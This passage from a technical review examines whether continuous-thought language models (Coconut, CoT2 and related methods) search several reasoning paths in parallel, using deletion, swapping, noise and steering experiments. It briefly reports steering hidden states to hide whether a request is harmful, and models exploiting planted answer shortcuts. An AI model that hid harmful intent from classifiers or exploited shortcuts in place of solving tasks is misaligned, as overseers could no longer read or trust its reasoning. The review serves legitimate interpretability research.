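The model scores 13.8 per cent, well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing between the two candidates, probably because it can output any token. If it were restricted to the two candidates, it could score this low only by systematically choosing the wrong one. Zhu and colleagues take the model's answer to be the highest-scoring token in the whole vocabulary, and a uniform guess among 40 tokens would be right 2.5 per cent of the time. Training also taught the model to output intermediate nodes, so without its thoughts it may well output a node from the middle of the search.

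The 81-point drop exaggerates how much the thoughts improve accuracy. The model never had to answer without thoughts in training, so some of its errors may come from the unfamiliar input. A two-layer model that Zhu and colleagues trained to answer directly solved about 75 per cent of its puzzles, which suggests the real gain is nearer 20 points. Scoring only the two candidates would give a fairer figure.

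Deleting the vectors is also only half of the second test, whether the answer depends on what the vector contains. Render-of-Thought also failed without its vectors, but it worked almost as well with vectors from a different problem. That is less likely here, because the node readings show that the thoughts clearly differ from problem to problem. But neither group reports swapping thoughts between problems, which would settle the question.

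### Width, depth and the training recipe

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues conclude that success depends much more on the width of the vectors than on the number of layers. Their main evidence is a comparison of models with about 15 million parameters each, in which the deeper models have narrower vectors. A two-layer model with 768-entry vectors reached 96.0 per cent, while a 12-layer model with 320-entry vectors reached 72.4 per cent. But they also trained deeper models at the full width, and the two sets of results together complicate their conclusion. All figures are averages over three runs.

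| Layers | Width | Accuracy with thoughts (%) | Without thoughts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 768 | 96.0 | 30.9 |
| 4 | 768 | 96.9 | 33.2 |
| 4 | 544 | 91.8 | 39.7 |
| 8 | 768 | 83.4 | 67.9 |
| 8 | 384 | 81.6 | 73.2 |
| 12 | 768 | 71.7 | 54.4 |
| 12 | 320 | 72.4 | 70.0 |

In these deep models, training probably fails to find the solution. Narrow vectors can't be the main problem, because cutting the width from 768 to 320 made no difference to accuracy with thoughts at 12 layers, and halving it at eight layers lowered accuracy by less than two points. A lack of capacity can't be the main problem either, because a 12-layer network can copy a two-layer one of the same width by having its extra layers add nothing.

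In the two-layer models, accuracy rose with vector width, from 64.9 per cent at 64 entries to 75.4 at 256, 91.6 at 384 and 96.7 at 768. The hand-built network needs three entries per token plus some for position, so a width of 256 should be plenty for 40 tokens. Wider vectors may make the solution easier to learn, even when narrower ones could hold it.

The deeper models also relied less on their thoughts. In the repeated runs that Rizvi-Martel and colleagues report in their appendix, the eight-layer model lost only 15 points of accuracy on average without thoughts. In the 8- and 12-layer models, the final answer appeared early in the thoughts, with no progression through the nodes in between. These results contradict the main text, which states that added depth does not lead to shortcuts, based on single runs in which every model lost a lot of accuracy without thoughts. Results vary a great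 deal between runs, and one four-layer model scored 61.8 per cent without thoughts, almost twice the average for its size. A deeper network can follow more edges in a single pass, so it needs a search spread over several thoughts less. The evidence for superposition in this work comes from the two- and four-layer models.

### Training a thought to be a mixture

Gozeten, Ildiz and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Chain of Thought Enables Parallel Exploration and Reasoning*, train the model on what each mixture should contain instead of leaving a superposition to emerge. Their method, CoT2, also feeds back soft tokens, which are probability-weighted averages of token embeddings, instead of Coconut's hidden states.

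In the main task, the model gets a list of numbers and must put a plus or minus sign in front of each to make the total as small as possible without being negative. For 2, 1 and 4, the answer is 1 (−2 − 1 + 4). Each partial sum is a state, and the possible sign choices form a tree with eight paths. The experimenters choose how many of these paths the training targets include, starting with those whose totals are closest to zero.

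| Paths in the target | Target after the first number | After the second | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −3 | 1 |
| 2 | half each on 2 and −2 | half each on 3 and −3 | 1 |
| 8 | half each on 2 and −2 | a quarter each on 3, 1, −1 and −3 | 1 |

With one path, this is ordinary training on written steps. With all eight, the model doesn't have to choose a sign until the last step. During training, the model received the correct mixtures for earlier steps as input, which worked better than using its own mixtures.

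On lists of four numbers from 1 to 9, a two-layer model with 32-entry vectors scored 98.9 per cent, against 92.6 for Coconut, 84.9 for written steps and 68.4 for no steps. On ProsQA, a four-layer model of the same width scored 93.4 per cent, against 90.0 for Coconut, 68.5 for written steps and 54.9 for no steps. Gozeten and colleagues also tested ProntoQA, a related set of logic puzzles, but those results are hard to use because they report both 98.0 and 75.4 per cent for what appears to be the same model.

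Coconut's 90 per cent at width 32 suggests that wide vectors are not generally necessary. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues' four-layer model got 53.9 per cent at the same width. The two groups used different problem formats and training schedules, and evidently these can matter more than width.

Width has a clearer effect when the task and training method are held fixed. The table shows accuracy on lists of four numbers, which have 16 possible paths.

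| Width | 1 path (%) | 4 paths (%) | 8 paths (%) | 16 paths (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 55.5 | 64.2 | 67.4 | 55.3 |
| 24 | 70.4 | 88.3 | 95.8 | 96.6 |
| 32 | 84.9 | 99.0 | 99.1 | 98.9 |

At a width of 16, asking for all 16 paths is no better than asking for one. At a width of 24, more paths help. At a width of 32, four paths are much better than one, but going from four to 16 brings no measurable further gain.

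Gozeten and colleagues explain the limit with a packing argument. If a decoder is to identify which $B$ of $v$ states are in a vector, even after a disturbance of size $\delta$, then every possible set needs its own ball of radius $\delta$, and no two balls may overlap. All of them have to fit into a ball of radius $1+\delta$, so

$$\binom{v}{B}\le\left(\frac{1+\delta}{\delta}\right)^{d}.$$

They treat $\delta$ as a constant and conclude that the width $d$ must grow at least in proportion to $B\log(v/B)$. But in an equal-weight average, swapping one state for another moves the vector by at most $2/B$, so the tolerance $\delta$ can't be larger than $1/B$. It therefore has to shrink as more states share the vector, which weakens the bound. For eight states among the 73 possible sums, with orthogonal embeddings, the bound requires about 10 entries. In the experiments, the practical threshold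 is between 16 and 24, which is compatible with the bound but not predicted by it.

To check that the trained model produces mixtures, they measured the entropy of its predictions, which is $\ln k$ for an even split over $k$ states. For a one-layer model, the entropy was 0.690, 1.368 and 1.959 after the first three numbers, equivalent to even splits over 2.0, 3.9 and 7.1 states. The targets contain up to 2, 4 and 8 states, or fewer when different signs lead to the same sum. At the last step, the entropy dropped to 0.246 as the model settled on an answer.

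*MUX* credits this kind of supervision with inducing parallel exploration, but the entropies show only that the model has learned to output the requested spread. The correct mixture after three numbers depends only on those three numbers, which are all in the prompt, so a model could compute it from the prompt at each step without using its earlier thoughts. The problem is also small, with only 495 different sets of four numbers from 1 to 9 if order doesn't matter. However, Gozeten and colleagues kept all orderings of a set on the same side of the training-validation split, which rules out the simplest kind of memorisation.

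It is also unclear how far the advantage extends beyond puzzles. *Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models* (2026) compares methods that build thoughts directly from written traces with methods that supervise the thoughts indirectly. Both kinds do worse than ordinary training on written steps when the traces are long and realistic.

### A one-layer network for sums

Gozeten and colleagues also prove that one layer is enough for the sign puzzle. Their hand-built network stores each partial sum $s$ as the pair $(\cos\omega s,\sin\omega s)$, where $\omega$ is a small fixed number. At each step, attention fetches the next number $d$ from the prompt, and the feed-forward layer adds it to every stored sum with the standard identity

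$$\cos\omega(s+d)=\cos\omega s\,\cos\omega d-\sin\omega s\,\sin\omega d$$

and its counterpart for the sine. It does the same for $s-d$ and writes those results into unused entries, so the number of stored sums doubles. At the end, the network discards every sum with a negative sine, because those sums are negative, and picks the largest cosine among the rest, which belongs to the smallest remaining sum.

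This differs from the parallel search in Zhu and colleagues' theorem because each path has its own entries in the vector, so paths neither overlap nor merge. For $n$ numbers, the vector needs $2^{n+1}+n+2$ entries, which is 38 for four numbers and about 2.1 million for 20. The network saves steps only by adding width for every path. Its vectors also aren't averages of token embeddings, so the proof doesn't describe the mixtures that the trained models use.

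### What reinforcement learning does to the mixture

After this training, Gozeten and colleagues applied reinforcement learning, rewarding the model only for a correct final answer. The model needs some randomness to try different solutions, so at each step they drew $K$ tokens from its probabilities and fed back the average of the tokens' embeddings. With $K=1$, this is ordinary sampling of written steps.

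They started from a one-layer model with 24 entries that had learned to write out its steps and scored 39.8 per cent on the sign puzzle. Reinforcement learning raised this to 49.0 per cent with $K=1$, 52.6 with $K=3$ and 49.7 with $K=6$. Most of the gain therefore comes from reinforcement learning, and mixing three tokens instead of one adds only 3.6 points.

The mixtures also became sharper. With $K=3$, the entropy at the first step fell from 0.37 to 0.06, so the model almost always chose the same token. In the wider model, with 32 entries, entropy held steady or rose at the third step for $K=3$ and $K=6$, but fell at the first two. Rewarding the right answer does not encourage a model to keep alternatives once it can identify the right branch. On ProsQA, the model that had already learned mixtures improved only from 93.4 to 94.2 per cent at best.

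### Adding a node to a thought

The third test requires changing one candidate inside a thought and following the consequences, which none of the experiments so far does. A small, informal steering experiment on the model that Zhu and colleagues trained comes closest. The experimenter built graphs in which the wrong candidate lies at the end of a three-edge chain whose nodes the search can't reach, then added the embedding of the chain's first node to the model's initial thought and watched which nodes the later thoughts favoured.

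The hand-built network would follow the chain from the added node, and both candidates would end up in the sum. The trained model did something similar. In an example graph, the added node joined the frontier and the search continued from it towards the wrong candidate. When the added vector was as long as the thought, the right candidate still ranked higher. With larger additions, the wrong candidate ranked higher on average. At about ten times the length of the thought, the difference between the candidates disappeared and the search broke down.

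These results support the view that the model extends whatever nodes the vector contains, but the effect varied so much between graphs of the same size that it holds only on average. The unreachable node already had a noticeable score in some thoughts before it was added, perhaps because the learned embeddings are not orthogonal. The experiment measured the inner product of the thought with each candidate, not the model's answer. It also didn't include the obvious control, an equally long vector in an unrelated direction.

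The search also failed on graphs that branched more widely than those in training, even without any interference. The hand-built network handles every graph up to its size limit, so the trained model has learned something narrower. Overlapping embeddings may be part of the reason, but unfamiliar graphs may be the bigger difficulty, since a vector with 768 entries has ample room to keep the embeddings of a few dozen nodes apart.

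### Parallel search or a hedged guess

High scores for several nodes have a simpler explanation than parallel search. *Emergence of Superposition* explains in its training analysis that a model that cannot identify the next node does best by spreading its prediction over several nodes. In GPT-2-style models, the inner products used to measure a thought's contents are also the logits for that prediction, so the high scores may only reflect the spread that training encourages.

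A thought that holds several candidate nodes is part of a search only if the next step extends all of them. The model might instead extend only the strongest node, or ignore the thought and work out each new guess from the prompt.

These possibilities differ at step 3 of the Rex puzzle, where wug leads to blicket (the answer) and zug leads to fep. A model that hedged between wug and zug but then continued only from wug would give no weight to fep, while a parallel search would give weight to both blicket and fep.

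Rizvi-Martel and colleagues' categories don't capture this difference. They count a node as a wrong neighbour only if it neighbours the correct path's current node. At step 3 that node is wug, so fep falls under "everything else". The wrong neighbours in their plots are what one would expect from a model that is always on the right path and unsure only about the next step. Zhu and colleagues' frontier group does include nodes like fep, but it averages them with the optimal node and its neighbours. A separate average for nodes reachable only through a wrong branch would be much more informative and would need no new training.

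Interventions can distinguish the possibilities more clearly. Suppose the thought after two steps contains wug with more weight than zug, and no longer contains the nodes before them. The table shows how interventions should affect the next thought.

| Change to the thought | The model extends every node | It follows the strongest node | It works from the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | blicket and fep | blicket | no fixed prediction |
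| Remove zug | blicket only | no effect | no effect |
| Remove wug | fep only | fep replaces blicket | no effect |
| Keep only the strongest node | blicket only | no effect | no effect |
| Add a weak unreachable node | its children appear as well | no effect | no effect |

The third test, removing zug, is the most useful because it should affect only a model that extends every node. The learned embeddings overlap, so subtracting zug's embedding would also change the weight of wug. The experimenter should instead remove a direction that has zero inner product with the other nodes' embeddings.

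The steering experiment gives some evidence against both alternatives. The search continued from the added node, which should not happen if the model works only from the prompt. In the example graph, the added vector was as long as the whole thought, so the added node was probably the strongest. A model that follows only the strongest node should then have dropped the right branch, but the model still chose the right candidate. This is one example from a noisy experiment, but it favours parallel extension.

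Gozeten and colleagues' theory suggests a broader check. To compare mixtures with sampled chains, they assume that a mixture of nodes leads to the same mixture of next steps:

$$p\Big(\cdot\,\Big|\,\sum_j\alpha_j e_j\Big)=\sum_j\alpha_j\,p(\cdot\mid e_j),$$

where $e_j$ is the embedding of state $j$ and $\alpha_j$ its weight. Under this assumption, one pass with the full mixture gives exactly the average result of infinitely many sampled chains. They argue that it is reasonable for tasks in which each step depends only on the current state, but they don't measure whether their trained models obey it. Doing so would be simple: run the model once on each state alone, average the predictions, and compare them with its prediction for the mixture. Exact equality is more than a search needs, since Zhu and colleagues' hand-built network equalises its weights and so breaks the formula. What matters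 is whether every state's successors appear in the output for the mixture.

Existing test results could also help show whether a model searches in parallel. If it does, it should often answer correctly even when the strongest node in an intermediate thought is on a wrong branch, because the right branch is still in the vector. A model that follows only the strongest node should do little better than chance on those problems, except those it can solve without searching.

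## Experiments on pretrained language models fine-tuned to think in vectors

The claim that continuous thoughts search in parallel began with a pretrained model. Hao and colleagues fine-tuned the 12-layer, 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on 17,886 ProsQA problems. It answered 97.0 per cent of 500 test problems correctly when it used six continuous thoughts in place of written steps. The same model trained to write out its steps reached 77.5 per cent. This second model often reached a dead end and invented an edge to continue, or followed real edges to a concept the question hadn't asked about.

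### How switching back to words suggested a search tree

The evidence for a search comes from stopping the thoughts early and reading the model's probabilities for the next written concept. The model could continue in writing from that point because the early stages of the curriculum had trained it to do so.

In one problem, an entity called Alex had four children in the graph: lempus, sterpus, zhorpus and grimpus. After one thought, lempus had the highest probability, but only 0.33. After two thoughts, the model gave a probability of 0.87 to rorpus, a child of grimpus. A model that followed only the most probable child at each step would have continued from lempus. Hao and colleagues concluded that the first thought had kept several children available, and compared the process to breadth-first search.

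The probabilities narrowed in a similar way across the whole test set. They were spread over the top few candidates after the first thought and more concentrated on one after the second. The model's estimates were also more accurate for concepts near the end of the graph than for concepts far from it, which would explain why delaying a choice helps.

These are probabilities for the next written word, so they can't distinguish parallel search from a hedged guess. The move from lempus to a child of grimpus could also come from a model that guesses afresh from the prompt each time, and guesses better the second time because the remaining path is shorter.

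### The gain without the thoughts

Hao and colleagues' own controls gave reason for caution. Two of them kept the curriculum but removed the continuous thoughts. One replaced each thought with a pause token, a learned vector that is the same for every problem, and the other put nothing in place of the deleted steps.

| Training of GPT-2 | ProsQA (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 77.5 | 42.9 |
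| Direct answer | 76.7 | 16.5 |
| Continuous thoughts with curriculum | 97.0 | 34.1 |
| Pause tokens with curriculum | 96.6 | 24.1 |
| Nothing in place of steps, with curriculum | 95.5 | 21.6 |
| Continuous thoughts without curriculum | 76.1 | 14.4 |

On ProsQA, all three models that went through the curriculum did about equally well, and continuous thoughts without the curriculum did no better than answering directly. The 20-point gain therefore comes almost entirely from the curriculum. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, continuous thoughts beat pause tokens by 10 points, so the vectors do help there.

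Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, found that the methods being compared had also been trained differently. In their replication with GPT-2, Coconut scored 98.0 per cent on ProsQA, written steps 74.2 and direct answers 76.0. But the Coconut model had trained for 50 epochs and the written-steps model for 25, and the direct-answer model had never seen the intermediate steps. They then trained a single model to answer in all three ways, depending on a control token. Its direct answers were exactly as accurate as its answers after continuous thoughts, and its written steps were only 6.0 points behind. Direct answers also matched continuous thoughts in a repeat of the experiment with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a Meta model with about a billion parameters.

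The curriculum likely helps in part because the model takes on one more internal step at each stage while still practicing the later ones. By the last stage, it has learned to do the whole chain without writing it out, regardless of what occupies the empty positions.

### The search pattern without recurrence

A Coconut model might search through its thoughts while an equally accurate pause-token model finds the answer another way. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested whether the search pattern itself depends on feeding hidden states back into the model.

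They repeated Hao and colleagues' measurement across the test set. After $k$ thoughts, they prompted the model with the word "Every" and recorded the probability it gave each concept $k$ steps from the start. If the model is searching several paths at once, the probability should be spread over several concepts early on, then shift toward those that lead to the answer. Few ProsQA graphs are deep, so they drew conclusions only up to four thoughts, where 182 problems remained.

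| Model | Feeds hidden states back | Staged curriculum | Pattern in GPT-2 | Pattern in Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | Yes | Yes | Present | Present |
| Pause tokens | No | Yes | Present | Present, perhaps more clearly |
| Coconut with mixed stages | Yes | Altered | Reversed | Peaks at a middle step |
| CODI | Yes | No | Weak | Weak |
| Written steps | No | No | Absent | Absent |
| No training on the task | No | No | Absent | Absent |

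The pause-token model is the control that reproduces the pattern. It uses Coconut's curriculum but starts each thought position from the same fixed vector, so it cannot carry a mixture of nodes from the end of one pass to the start of the next. The model with mixed stages keeps the recurrence, but 30 per cent of its training draws are examples from another stage of the curriculum. In GPT-2, the probability it assigns to the right concepts starts high and falls with depth, whereas a search should produce the opposite.

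The last two rows limit what the controls show. Base GPT-2 gave almost no probability to the relevant concepts, so it did not show the search pattern, although Aswal and colleagues write in their introduction that such patterns can emerge even in untrained models with added thought positions. Like some of the trained models, base GPT-2 did attend substantially to the thought positions.

The curriculum explains these results well, without requiring a vector that carries the frontier. It trains the model to write step $k+1$ after $k$ placeholders, which is also what the measurement tests. The model's probability is spread out at early steps because they are hard to predict, and it concentrates as later steps become easier.

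Two networks can produce the same probabilities in different ways, so matching probabilities don't rule out parallel search. The way to settle the question is to intervene on the thoughts.

### Removing the thoughts and pasting in others

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues used Hao and colleagues' curriculum to fine-tune GPT-2 and three sizes of SmolLM2, a family of small open models. They then deleted the thoughts and compared the probabilities the model gave to the two candidate answers. Aswal and colleagues also deleted the thoughts in their models.

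| Study | Model | Written steps (%) | With thoughts (%) | Thoughts removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rizvi-Martel and colleagues | GPT-2 (124M) | 85.3 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Rizvi-Martel and colleagues | SmolLM2-135M | 72.7 | 93.3 | 92.3 |
| Rizvi-Martel and colleagues | SmolLM2-360M | 85.0 | 98.7 | 98.0 |
| Rizvi-Martel and colleagues | SmolLM2-1.7B | 98.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Aswal and colleagues | GPT-2 (124M) | 79.0 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
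| Aswal and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.8 | 99.6 | 99.6 |

Removing the thoughts never lowered the score by more than 1.0 point. The table also shows that Coconut's advantage over written steps nearly disappears in the two models with a billion parameters or more, because those models also answer almost every question correctly with written steps.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested the same question by stopping their models after zero to five of the usual six thoughts. On ProsQA and the related ProntoQA puzzles, the models rarely needed any thoughts to reach the answer they gave after all six. The models that reasoned in written steps needed between 47 and 98 per cent of their reasoning.

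Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also measured each concept's share of the probability in the thoughts, as they had in their small models. In the fine-tuned GPT-2, the final answer had the largest share at every position. In the model with written steps, the next concept had the largest share until the last step, when the answer did. They conclude that Coconut finds the answer in a single pass over the question and then copies it from thought to thought.

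When Aswal and colleagues looked at the whole vocabulary instead of only the concepts, the top token at every thought was the marker that introduces the answer. The model seems ready to answer as soon as the question ends.

This conflicts with Hao and colleagues' tree less than it appears to. Dilgren and Wiegreffe argue that the top candidate in Hao and colleagues' analysis was already the final answer, but that can't be right for the Alex problem, where the top candidate after one thought was a child of Alex. The two readings measure different things, and a model that already has the answer can produce both results. It names the next concept when prompted to continue a written chain, as the curriculum taught it to, even if its thoughts favour the answer when read directly.

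The deletion results have some limits. The GPT-2 figures from Rizvi-Martel and colleagues come from one training run, though results from the other models are similar. They also found that GPT-2 solved 17 of the 500 test problems only with its thoughts. On these, the answer had 25 to 35 per cent of the probability among concepts, so the thoughts may help on a few hard cases. Deletion can also underestimate a component's normal contribution, because a network may have a second route to the answer that takes over when the first is removed.

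Pasting thoughts from one problem into another avoids that last difficulty. Aswal and colleagues saved the hidden states from one problem, ran the model on a second problem with a different answer, pasted in the saved states, and measured how far the output moved back towards the first answer. On ProsQA, pasting in the thoughts of the GPT-2 Coconut model had essentially no effect, even when they pasted in all of them at once, while pasting in the hidden states of the question had a strong effect. The experiments on small models lacked this swap, which shows that the fine-tuned model's answer doesn't depend on what its thoughts contain.

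The thoughts also hardly change from one step to the next. Aswal and colleagues tried to predict each thought from the ones before it, and on ProsQA no rule they fitted did meaningfully better than copying the previous thought. In a search, the first few thoughts should differ as new concepts enter the frontier, though they would stop changing once the search had finished.

Aswal and colleagues argue against concluding that the thoughts have no effect on the model's answers. They found the directions in each thought to which the training loss was most sensitive and multiplied that part of the vector by up to 100. At high multiples, this changed significantly more answers than amplifying random directions did, so they describe the influence of the thoughts as a matter of degree. But setting the same part to zero did not reduce accuracy. The experiment shows that an exaggerated thought can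 disturb the answer, which falls far short of showing that the model uses its thoughts to search.

### Why one pass is enough on ProsQA

The puzzles make a shortcut possible. Hao and colleagues grow each graph from two starting nodes, one of which is the entity in the question. Of these two nodes, the right candidate descends only from the entity, and the wrong candidate only from the other. Hao and colleagues keep the two resulting families of concepts similar in size so that a model can't simply pick the larger one.

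A model can still solve the problem without finding the path, because there are only two possible answers and ruling out one establishes the other. It could trace backwards from a candidate and reject it on reaching the wrong starting node, or it could learn which family a concept belongs to from the statements around it. The average shortest path is 3.8 steps, and GPT-2 has 12 layers in which to follow it from either end.

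None of these experiments identifies the shortcut the models use. The models might even perform a parallel search inside a single pass, while they read the question. That would differ from the mechanism in Zhu and colleagues' theorem, because no continuous thought would carry the frontier.

### A curriculum that makes the thoughts matter

The best defense of the original claim is that the usual curriculum encourages the shortcut. At every stage, the text that follows the thoughts ends with the final answer, so the model is repeatedly trained to go straight from question to answer.

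Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, tested this with two changes to training. They kept mixing in examples from earlier stages, and in the early stages they trained the model to predict only the next step after its thoughts, not the rest of the chain or the answer. To measure how much GPT-2 then relied on its thoughts, they added a random noise vector to each one, typically more than 100 times as long as the thought vector, which was enough to wipe out its contents.

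| Curriculum | ProsQA, clean (%) | With noise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.8 | 97.8 |
| Earlier stages mixed in | 97.4 | 94.8 |
| Next step only | 93.6 | 93.8 |
| Both changes | 93.6 | 4.4 |

With both changes, noise destroyed the model's performance, so fine-tuning a pretrained model doesn't inevitably lead it to bypass its thoughts. (The main results in the same paper give 89.0 per cent for the original curriculum under noise instead of 97.8, but either figure is far from 4.4.)

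This affects how to interpret the contrast with small models, which Rizvi-Martel and colleagues cite pretraining as a likely cause of. But they trained their from-scratch models on Zhu and colleagues' sparser schedule, which never trains a model to produce the rest of the chain. That schedule is similar to the next-step training that helped Cui and colleagues remove the shortcut. The two groups of models differ in curriculum, vocabulary and problem format as well as in pretraining, so the comparison doesn't show which difference matters. The obvious next experiment is to fine-tune a pretrained GPT-2 on Zhu and colleagues' schedule.

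The result still falls well short of evidence for search. As with the small models, an accuracy far below 50 per cent suggests that the model mostly named neither candidate, as one would expect if a huge vector had disrupted its output altogether. The accuracy of models with written steps fell to about zero when Cui and colleagues added the same noise to the token just before the answer. The experiment shows that the altered model can't work around a corrupted thought. Cui and colleagues did not swap thoughts between problems in this model or check whether a thought held several concepts. Without noise, the model's accuracy was four points lower than with the original curriculum.

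Stronger supervision of the thoughts also reduces the shortcut. CoLaR trains each vector to match an average over several consecutive tokens of the written reasoning. When Cui and colleagues applied it to Llama, noise lowered its accuracy on ProsQA from 98.2 to 60.9 per cent. CoLaR's vectors are mixtures by design, but they combine successive tokens from one path rather than alternative paths.

### Mathematics problems, where the thoughts carry content

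GSM8K provides better evidence that the thoughts contribute to the answer. When Aswal and colleagues removed the thoughts, GPT-2's accuracy with Coconut fell from 35.7 to 7.7 per cent, and Llama's from 33.2 to 12.1. In GPT-2, replacing all the thoughts for one problem with those from another moved the output strongly towards the other problem's answer. In Llama, the same swap had almost no effect, so even on GSM8K the result depends on the model.

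A model trained to answer only after Coconut's thoughts depends on them, but a model also trained to answer directly does just as well without them. In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's models that could answer in three ways, using the thoughts changed GSM8K accuracy by less than one point compared with answering directly, for both GPT-2 and Llama.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe then tried to read the thoughts. In one problem, GPT-2 had to work out how long Carmen spent on puzzles if she solved three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at five minutes each. At three positions in its reasoning, the top-scoring tokens were 30, 40 and 70, which are the two subtotals and the answer. To test this on many problems, they searched the ten highest-scoring tokens at each position for the numbers of a known correct solution, in the right order.

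For Coconut on GPT-2, they found a complete solution in 93 per cent of the problems it answered correctly when they allowed numbers from the question as inputs to each step, and in 65 per cent when they did not. For Coconut on Llama and both CODI models, they found one in 65 to 71 per cent with those numbers allowed but only 8 to 17 per cent without, because the thoughts mostly held results and not the numbers used to compute them. They found solutions borrowed from other problems in at most 8 per cent of cases, so the matches are not just chance results of a permissive search.

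A second method did not require the solution in advance. It proposed a calculation for each thought, changed one of the numbers in the question, and checked whether the number read from the thought changed accordingly. In Coconut on GPT-2, the method found a complete chain for 93 per cent of correct answers when one of three checks had to succeed at each step, and for 67 per cent when all three had to. For wrong answers, the rate was up to 62 percentage points lower.

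These readings look like ordinary step-by-step calculation in compressed form, though Dilgren and Wiegreffe caution that a readable chain may not be the one the model uses. The readings also show only a single chain. Aswal and colleagues counted how often a thought contained two or more different intermediate results and found low rates in every model they tested. Two results in one thought would not necessarily be alternatives, since Carmen's 30 and 40 are both needed for the answer.

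### Many continuations from one thought

Cui and colleagues tested the breadth-first idea on GSM8K because the shortcut is weakest there. They used a GPT-2 model trained with earlier stages mixed into the curriculum, since mixing raised accuracy from 34.1 to 41.1 per cent. After a given number of thoughts, they switched the model to writing, sampled 100 continuations, and counted the different next steps. For comparison, they had a model that reasons in writing generate the same number of steps without randomness, then sampled from it.

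| Steps already taken | Different next steps, thoughts | Different next steps, written | At least one of 100 right, thoughts (%) | At least one of 100 right, written (%) | Majority right, thoughts (%) | Majority right, written (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.8 | 3.7 | 82.3 | 62.2 | 44.2 | 44.1 |
| 3 | 20.0 | 2.7 | 75.7 | 48.3 | 40.0 | 42.7 |
| 5 | 15.8 | 1.3 | 69.1 | 44.1 | 39.4 | 43.6 |

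The thoughts left far more continuations open. Cui and colleagues conclude that a thought can encode several possibilities but that the model prunes them as it goes, whereas a true breadth-first search would keep accumulating them.

Both halves of that conclusion go beyond what the data show. A wide range of samples may again reflect only uncertainty. The right answer appears more often among 100 varied attempts partly because more of the attempts differ. The majority vote would benefit if the model were really weighing alternatives, but it is no better than with written steps and mostly worse. The decline doesn't show pruning either, because a mathematics problem has no frontier that must grow with every step, and the samples have fewer places to diverge as fewer steps remain.

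They also propose a trade-off in which stronger supervision makes models rely on their thoughts but leaves less room for alternatives. On GPT-2, CoLaR gave 3.2 different final answers on average, and the modified Coconut gave 15.8. On Llama, though, CoLaR gave 7.6, more than the 6.4 from CODI, which is more weakly supervised. The trade-off may exist, but it isn't consistent across these two models.

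### Models with seven or eight billion parameters

Most of these experiments use models with fewer than two billion parameters, and larger ones might behave differently. Hao and colleagues found that continuous thoughts raised a three-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on GSM8K from 26.0 per cent with direct answers to 31.7 per cent, but an eight-billion-parameter model gained only 1.4 points. They suggest that extensive training on text makes the switch to vectors harder.

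Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, fine-tuned four models of this size on ProntoQA, using either five continuous thoughts or written steps. They then tested the models on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and swapped the reasoning between questions.

| Model | Thoughts: own (%) | Swapped (%) | Answers changed (%) | Written: own (%) | Swapped (%) | Answers changed (%) |
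|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 60.9 | 61.0 | 17.9 | 62.8 | 43.4 | 52.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 39.7 | 40.6 | 7.8 | 75.2 | 25.3 | 73.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.3 | 69.9 | 11.4 | 75.2 | 37.3 | 62.3 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 74.4 | 71.0 | 23.1 | 70.5 | 23.7 | 74.9 |

Swapping written steps severely reduced accuracy, while swapping continuous thoughts changed up to 23 per cent of answers but had little net effect on how many were right.

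In a steering experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise a property in the hidden states, such as whether a request was harmful, and then shifted the reasoning vectors just far enough to hide that property. For Llama 3 8B, shifting the written steps changed the output as intended in 50 per cent of cases, while shifting the continuous thoughts did so in 5 per cent. For Qwen, the figures were 11.9 and 9.6 per cent. When they tried to give Llama 3 8B a happier personality, it adopted that personality in every case when they shifted the written steps, but in under 4 per cent of cases when they shifted the continuous thoughts.

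They also planted shortcuts in the data. In MMLU, they skewed which answer options were correct. In HotpotQA, where questions require combining several facts, they put a passage before the question that was full of material related to the expected answer but didn't state it. Coconut models consistently used these shortcuts. This makes them less reliable but provides little evidence about superposition, since a model could follow several paths on ordinary questions and still use a shortcut when one is available.

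The choice of task weakens all these tests as evidence against search. The models had learned to use continuous thoughts on logic puzzles but were then tested on factual knowledge, safety behaviour and personality, none of which involves a graph. Even if the thoughts encoded a search frontier on ProntoQA, there would have been no frontier to encode on MMLU. A swap on the puzzles themselves would be more informative at this scale.

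*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* reports more favourable evidence about the thoughts. In experiments on models of up to eight billion parameters, a linear map could recover the hidden states of written steps from the thoughts. Small edits to an early thought, designed to produce a chosen answer, changed the model's answer in 21.5 to 24.1 per cent of cases. But deleting every thought changed only 10.7 per cent of answers, and transplanting the whole series from another problem changed 2.5 per cent, compared with 95.0 per cent for a transplanted written chain. The edits show that changing the thoughts can steer the model's answer, but the transplants suggest that the answer normally depends little on them.

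The influence may also be uneven from one thought to the next. According to Aswal and colleagues' summary, *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* studied Coconut and CODI on models of up to four billion parameters and found that a model's output leans towards an answer early, before its hidden states commit to one. That would leave some room for alternatives in between, though the delay alone doesn't show that the model is searching through them.

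### Larger systems that feed hidden states back

Newer systems use continuous thoughts mainly to improve speed and reduce cost. *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (Zou, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes HybridAgent, built from Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. HybridAgent reasons in vectors and switches to text when it has to call a tool such as a search engine or a Python interpreter. Across 11 benchmarks, it improved performance by an average of 10.4 per cent over competing agents while using 35.5 to 54.7 per cent fewer tokens.

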